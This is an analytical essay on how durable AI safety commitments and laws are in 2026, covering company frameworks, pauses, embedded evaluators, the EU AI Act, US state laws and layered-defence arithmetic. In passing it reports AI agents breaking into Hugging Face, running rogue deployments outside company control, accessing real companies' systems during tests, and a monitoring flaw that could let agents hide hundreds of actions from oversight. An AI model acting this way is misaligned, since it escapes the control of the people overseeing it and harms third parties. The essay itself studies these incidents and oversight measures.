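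OpenAI's current rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's top threshold for cybersecurity is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early evidence that Astra might qualify. It confirmed this on 1 September after more tests.

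OpenAI was already changing its safeguards by then. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for all work with Astra, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. Work that didn't meet the new standards had to wait. OpenAI then decided to go ahead, and AFP reported that it began releasing Astra on 3 September. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released a second model with this rating in November, but only to a small group of vetted customers.

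Reaching the top threshold therefore delayed some work and restricted access, but it didn't keep either model off the market. Frameworks are meant to work this way. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add protection, and it stops only if it can't.

It is hard to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, criticises the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how sure the company has to be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A requirement this vague is weak rather than brittle because it is hard to break.

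### What a promise costs

The safety tax is the extra money or time, or the loss of performance, involved in making a system safer. In a rare estimate of part of this tax, OpenAI says its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. If total computing is fixed, those models do about 17% less work. A pause is a larger tax because it delays all the work.

Competition adds to the tax. Suppose a company acts only on its own costs and benefits. It keeps a promise as long as

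*T* + *L* < *R* + *B*

where *T* is the safety tax, *L* is the business it loses to competitors who don't pay that tax, *R* is what breaking the promise would cost it in trust, staff and official attention, and *B* is its own share of the harm that the safeguard prevents.

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $500 billion, so it is worth $5 billion to society. The company would bear a tenth of the damage, which makes *B* $0.5 billion, and breaking its promise to use the safeguard would cost it another $1 billion. With no competitors, the company keeps the promise, because the safeguard costs less than the $1.5 billion it expects to lose by breaking it. If a competitor without the safeguard takes $2 billion of its business, keeping the promise costs $3 billion, and the company drops the safeguard even if its staff are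 as conscientious as before. The safeguard's value to society is still five times its $1 billion price.

A company may still keep its promise if its competitors have to bear the same burden, which removes *L*, or if outsiders can easily see when it breaks the promise, which raises *R*.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The version in force from May 2025 still contained the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update to the policy so far.

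The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One firm plan covers models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons. For these, Anthropic says it will keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry have security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. Its own plan for such models is to fund ambitious security research projects, and it says it can't commit to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own.

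Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute had been growing 9-fold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year.

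If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to delay until it has done the same. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when stopping would lose Anthropic the most business. The policy also states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

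The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. The formula describes the same mechanism, but Anthropic also counts a loss to the public. Its policy says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The second reason is that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

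The argument is reasonable if competitors would carry on. But every company can make it about the others, and it leaves out the chance that a competitor would follow a good example. When Anthropic promised in September to host outside evaluators, OpenAI promised the same on the same day, although that is a much smaller commitment than a pause.

On 10 February Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old policy's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. The new policy took effect two weeks later. This timing fits the claim that companies drop promises as those promises come close to constraining them. However, Anthropic changed the policy openly, under rules that had always allowed changes. It had not found that any model crossed the threshold when it withdrew the promise, so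 this case doesn't show whether it would have kept it.

In exchange, the company took on less demanding duties that it is more likely to keep. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and about once a year it commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. If it decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and an oversight trust have to approve the report. In the terms Bush and colleagues used for engineered systems, the new policy performs less well within its limits, but its performance may decline more gradually beyond them.

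In an early outside review in May, METR (2026) judged that the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample. The review is a good sign that outsiders can disagree in public. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision on risk, and they do not have to wait for a reviewer to agree.

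According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework has since April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. This condition may be easy to meet. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one adds less risk, so the more careless the first developer was, the easier it is for OpenAI to justify relaxing its own rules. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it has the same weakness when several companies apply it in turn.

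### Models that only the company uses

Many commitments apply when a company releases a model, but the Hugging Face agents were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reported on a press briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy. Chan said that models inside companies often haven't gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release don't represent the settings in which they have used the model.

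The day before, the two had published a paper with co-authors who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that AI could soon speed up its own development. If that happens, the most dangerous period may come while a model is still inside the company, where rules about release offer no protection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about outside testers, who until recently often saw a model only shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier.

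The commitments are incomplete here rather than brittle, and companies have begun to extend them. Anthropic's risk reports must cover an unreleased model if its risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those of earlier models, though Anthropic itself judges whether they are. The reports must always cover models that do large-scale research on their own. OpenAI now monitors training and testing with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

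Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information about their internal use of AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running outside the company's control, but could not have made them very robust. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The companies took part voluntarily, so any of them could refuse next time.

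### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that voluntary commitments are not brittle is that both leading companies stopped valuable work in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many projects involving Astra and cybersecurity remained paused.

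OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got limited internet access in September, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic suspended external cyber tests and its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own incidents. Anthropic later resumed the tests with new security requirements for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a commercial blog post by Captain Compliance.

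These pauses were costly, but most of them followed an incident. Breaking a promise is riskier after a public breach, because customers, employees and prosecutors are paying attention, so even a company that cared nothing for its framework might have paused for two weeks. OpenAI cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the August pause. In Astra's case, a threshold did lead to action before the model had caused any known harm, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused without the breach.

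Better evidence would be a company stopping work at considerable expense when nobody outside it had demanded this. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since it followed internal tests, although the company was already under scrutiny. Anthropic's decision in February to discard three days of training came before the summer's incidents but cost little. A clear case on the other side came in early July, when OpenAI had private warnings about its agents but faced no public pressure, and resumed cyber tests three days after the agents had taken down a server. On balance, companies seem to act mainly after visible failures, with the decision to shelve Astra a partial exception.

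### The White House accord and outside evaluators

If competition leads companies to break their promises, they might do better to make the same promises together. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

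A shared promise can reduce the business a careful company loses, but only if the other companies keep it too. The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, and developers who haven't signed can ignore it. It also allows very different levels of effort, as Anthropic and OpenAI have shown in hosting outside evaluators.

In September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations.

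| Evaluator and host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access broadly like that of the company's own risk teams; they can publish without prior approval, with limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently |
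| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

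CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an outsider would most need to know to judge whether those commitments are brittle.

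Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can have substantial conversations only with employees the company has approved. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

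OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also notes the important concession that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something, readers may at least learn that it did.

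Even narrow access can be useful. In a three-week pilot that began in July, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

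According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the November programme supports its commitments under the accord. That may be right, since the accord calls only for independent assessment and a six-week project is an assessment. OpenAI's promise of employee-like access was more specific, but about two months later it offered something narrower. OpenAI may still expand the programme, but so far this is a clearer example of a brittle commitment than Anthropic's policy change, because OpenAI has not openly withdrawn the promise.

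### Safety cases and draft standards

OpenAI has also changed what it requires before continuing with a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under an ordinary threshold, a developer continues unless a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that continuing is safe, so an inconclusive test counts against continuing. OpenAI had already applied similar reasoning in August, when it held back its largest training run to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. IT之家 reports that the process now requires stronger evidence of this throughout training, and that OpenAI accepts that the process will slow releases.

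This would be a real improvement if an independent reviewer could reject the company's argument. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report suggests that a company can be satisfied with a case that outsiders find unconvincing. Much of the evidence also comes from tests that a model may recognise as tests. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety-case documents during its project, and the two plan a second project in early 2027 on how test results affect release decisions.

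The UK's AI Security Institute plans voluntary standards that will also cover risk management, and in its November letter it promised drafts within weeks. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, developers now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they stay within those limits. Common standards may make it easier to compare companies and to notice when one falls behind, even without penalties. They would help most if they specified who may check a company's work and what they may see, since evaluators currently have to negotiate this with each company.

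## Laws and regulators

A law can settle questions that outside evaluators now have to negotiate with each company, such as who may check its work and what happens if the company refuses. But the threshold that decides which models a law covers can become a poor measure of risk, and legislators can postpone or repeal the duties it imposes. A regulator may also lack the information or skill to enforce those duties, and its authority does not extend beyond its jurisdiction.

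### Thresholds

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as a risk of large-scale harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. These providers must assess and reduce the risk. To decide which models are covered, the Act starts from training compute, the number of arithmetical operations that went into training. Article 51, in the European Commission's official text of July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is

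operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but it is convenient because developers can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The European Commission, in its 2024 Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, described the compute threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies.

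Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released earlier in 2025. This is a good argument against treating compute as a measure of capability. Both models are almost certainly above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so the Act still applies to GPT-5. The problem is worse when a threshold falls between two such models. Several American bills use 10²⁶, which would cover a weak model just above that threshold but not a stronger one just below it.

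Article 51 counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, which should include refinement after the initial run. It does not count the extra compute a model uses when answering customers, although Bengio and colleagues found that this has become an important source of new capability.

More efficient training is a harder problem. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year (an invented rate). An ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, and the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering it. But cheaper hardware lets more companies exceed 10²⁵, so a regulator who wanted to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold. The Commission's document allows for raising it, since the Commission expects the set of covered models to change as technology advances and society adapts. That makes sense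 if society has adapted, for example by screening DNA orders better. Otherwise, raising the threshold would exempt models that are as dangerous as before.

The usual reply is that the threshold is only a starting point. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes it as "initial" and states that the Commission should adjust it and add tests of capability. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. *Annex XIII*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic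 risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

The EU threshold is therefore less brittle than a fixed cut-off, because the duties can extend to models below 10²⁵. But someone has to notice a model before it can be designated. Providers are supposed to tell the Commission when they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Commission has limited means of checking. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

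### Postponed duties

The best example of postponement is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions, policing and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up national authorities.

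| Rules | Apply from | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Left in force |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Left in force |
| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
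| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Added |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The delay may have effects long after the new date because it gives companies sixteen more months to launch high-risk systems that the requirements may never cover. A system that reaches the market before that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to public authorities. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same model without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

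The final law is firmer than the Commission's proposal. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission had proposed to make the delay depend on whether standards were ready, which would have let slow standard-setters affect the timetable. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. They could still vote for another delay, and companies that have seen one postponement may reasonably wait before spending money on compliance.

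The Omnibus also shows that legislators can strengthen a law while delaying parts of it. Its new ban on intimate images covers a harm that most company frameworks leave out. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban applies to systems built to produce such images, and to general image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, adequate safeguards should reflect the state of the art, with refusal training and output filters as examples. The standard can therefore rise as safeguards improve, without a new vote, but it will be harder to apply to open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

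### Enforcement since August

The Omnibus did not change the powers over general-purpose models that the Commission has held since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to begin with informal "compliance dialogues" and to use these powers where the dialogues are not enough.

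The AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One concerned the safety and security of models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission sent further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder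 to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. After four months, the AI Office was still at an early step with both companies. That isn't especially slow for a regulator, but an AI company can release several models before a case ends.

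The cases may also depend on whether the AI Act covers testing, since it exempts some research. In September, Google gave a third example, saying that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

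The facts of the Hugging Face breach may help the Commission, because some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a research exemption seems easier to claim for an unreleased model. If the Commission loses the argument, the AI Act will have a gap at the stage where the most serious known incidents occurred.

### Regulators' staff, money and access

A few days before the Commission's powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit using them would have 36 people. The whole AI Office has about 125 staff, according to AFP. The research group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A small office can send a questionnaire, but checking the answers takes people who know how to test models, and AI companies are competing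 to hire them.

Britain has spent more on this expertise but gives its testers less legal power. An opinion column in Mint calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. At $1.30 to the pound, that annual budget is more than eight times the $10 million the column gives for the equivalent American agency. However, AISI sees models before release only because developers have agreed to show them.

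This dependence became a problem in September 2026, when the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. AISI has since published results for Claude Mythos 5.2, so it regained access to Anthropic's newest models.

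The Indian Express reported that Narayan admitted a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The voluntary arrangement had let AISI produce some of the best public evidence on safeguards. It was brittle because it depended on companies being free to cooperate, and a request from another government could interrupt it within weeks.

A legal right of access would help if a company refused to let regulators test its model, but perhaps not if the US government restricted access. The EU has such a right, and AFP reported that it still took months to test Anthropic's Mythos, after US export control orders. An EU official conceded that this could happen again. Neither British expertise nor European law gave regulators a reliable way to examine an American model without Washington's consent. The leading companies are in the United States,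 but the US agency that tests their models has a much smaller budget.

Regulators can partly make up for a lack of staff by getting other people to report problems. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and secure channels for whistleblowers, as well as a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who reports that a test went wrong can save an inspector weeks of work. Such reports could matter a good deal for incidents that stay inside a company.

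### Laws that end at a border

The United States has no general federal law on advanced AI, so the states have acted first. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have also passed laws. States have limited authority over companies outside their borders, and the federal government has tried to restrict the states further.

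In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute, and quotes privacy campaigner Alan Butler, who argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

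Even so, the pressure has probably had results in two states, though the reports don't prove it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Butler's organisation says the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law despite a technology trade group's request for a veto.

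Companies reasonably complain about conflicting state rules. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The association's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel on 1 December that conflicting definitions and duties cost small companies most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The complaint is weaker for laws on the most advanced models, because those laws mostly exempt small companies. For example, the heaviest duties in the Utah bill applied only to developers that earned at least $500 million a year.

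The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a "floor" instead, which would let states keep stricter laws. The new text had not appeared by the end of that month. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes a floor more likely, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may still move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At the start of December, Congress had not yet decided whether to override the state laws.

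The UK had no frontier AI bill by September 2026, and in its letter to the prime minister in late November, AISI still proposed voluntary standards. Every leading developer that AISI wants to test is based abroad, so even if Parliament passed a strong law, Britain would have to enforce it mainly by controlling access to its own market.

A law can influence companies and benefit people outside its territory. The AI Act applies to any provider that sells its model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and a developer may find it cheaper to follow one set of safety procedures everywhere than to keep a separate set for Europe. If California makes a company publish its safety framework, people in Texas or Britain can read it too.

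But the EU can be reluctant to use the power its market gives it. An official told AFP that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. Removing a model from the market would hurt European customers as well as the company. The threat of removal would also do little to deter someone who releases open weights and sells nothing in Europe. The Commission is therefore seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

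### How an incomplete law can still help

A law that doesn't cover every model or stop attacks itself can still reduce harm by making other protections more reliable. If it requires companies to report faults, allow audits or pay for damage, they have more reason to maintain their filters and monitors, and outsiders are more likely to notice when they don't.

In the earlier example of a $1 billion safeguard, keeping the promise to use it cost the company $3 billion, including $2 billion of business lost to a careless competitor, while breaking the promise cost $1.5 billion. Suppose the company has a turnover of $50 billion, so that the largest fine under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion. If the company were certain to pay that fine, breaking the promise would cost $3 billion, the same as keeping it. With a one-in-five chance of the fine, the expected cost of breaking it would be only $1.8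 billion, so the company would still drop the safeguard. But if the law made the competitor use the safeguard too, the company would avoid the $2 billion loss, and keeping the promise would be cheaper even without a fine. Applying the law equally to competitors may therefore matter more than the size of the penalty, and a law that didn't cover the careless competitor would be much less useful.

Liability makes a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the same example, a company liable for all the damage would save $5 billion on average by using the safeguard, well above the $3 billion cost. However, no company can pay more than it has. If this one could pay at most $100 billion, a 1% chance of disaster would cost it only $1 billion on average. Even with the $1 billion it would lose in trust and staff by breaking its promise, its expected loss would be $2 billion, which is less than the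 cost of keeping the promise. Liability should therefore work better for harms a company can afford to pay for than for catastrophes. The EU has for now shelved its planned AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers responsible.

Incident reporting is cheaper, but its value depends on which systems and incidents the rules cover. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) argues for registering frontier models before deployment, reporting incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and extending audits to testing. August, a professional auditor, describes a university chatbot that had opened students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody had to record it. The AI Act's reporting duties for high-risk systems would not have applied to such a chatbot, and a near miss that causes no harm does not count as a serious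 incident under the Act.

OpenAI's July breach is a useful test of her proposal. Under a 15-day deadline like Utah's, a report on the 27 June alarm would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack began. A duty to report near misses would also have covered the warning signs in late May, and could have alerted a regulator by mid-June. The regulator would then have needed someone who understood why the agents' message board mattered, which OpenAI's own leaders had missed.

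So far, the clearest effect of these laws is that regulators know more about AI companies. The European Commission says the AI Act has forced companies to hand over information, though it would not give AFP details. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are more specific evidence, because the AI Office could insist on more after it found the voluntary documents insufficient. The Commission also says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and are applying it. Signing is weak evidence that a company's models are safer, since the companies that sign may be those that already followed most of the code.

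There is not yet good evidence that any of these laws has prevented serious harm from advanced AI. OpenAI's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk had applied for almost a year when its agents broke into Hugging Face. That suggests an unenforced duty was not enough, but it is little evidence about an enforced one, because the Commission could not enforce the duty until three weeks after the breach. Claims that fines, audits or liability will make companies maintain better safeguards are still predictions. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed in their safety practices, and their replies may provide better evidence. Outsiders would also need to know whether the companies made those changes because of the law or because of the breaches.

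## Layered defence and the assumption that layers fail independently

Every filter, sandbox, company promise and law described so far lets something through. The usual argument for layering them is that none has to be perfect, because harm has to get past all of them. The strength of this argument depends on how often the layers fail on the same cases, which nobody can work out from their separate failure rates.

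### From reactors and rockets to AI

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the basic idea behind layered defence in 1956, while trying to make a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that he proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts. Engineers soon noticed that redundancy also let them calculate very low failure rates without running enough tests to measure them. If a part fails once in 10,000 uses and an independent backup does too, both should fail together once in 100 million.

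Nuclear engineers call their version defence in depth. A power station combines physical barriers, backup safety systems and emergency plans so that its operators never rely on one alone. American regulators also tell operators to keep these barriers independent and to guard against common-cause failures, in which one event disables several layers. Independence can therefore be lost if people do not maintain it.

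The Swiss cheese model comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, who used it in 1990 to explain accidents. The holes in the slices move and change size. Some are mistakes made on the day of the accident, and others come from much earlier decisions, such as packing two drugs in similar boxes.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues applied the model to machine learning in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), treating different lines of safety research as the slices. In 2023, Casper and colleagues, writing about the limits of training models on human feedback, doubted that developers would easily find methods whose failures were uncorrelated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind now both appeal to defence in depth. Dung and Mai prefer this approach to searching for one perfect technique,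 but argue that its value depends on how much the failures overlap.

### The arithmetic of overlapping failures

Dung and Mai give the two extremes. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and do so independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the layers add no protection.

The Ariane 5 rocket came close to the second extreme on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software produced a number too big for the computer to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical and shut down for the same reason.

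Most real layers are somewhere in between. For two layers with miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful cases that both let through, is

*p₁p₂* + *ρ* √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

The first term is the probability that both layers fail if their failures are independent. The second is the added probability of joint failure, which grows with *ρ*, the correlation between the two layers' failures. If each layer misses 10% of cases, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

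| Correlation | Harmful cases that both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | none |

Even at a correlation of 0.43, a second layer roughly halves the number of harmful cases that get through, so it may well be worth adding. But the share that gets through is almost five times the 1% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

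The correlation between two layers' misses can also understate how much those misses overlap. If one layer misses 10% of cases and the other 1%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.30. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection. It is safer to measure how many of one layer's misses the other catches.

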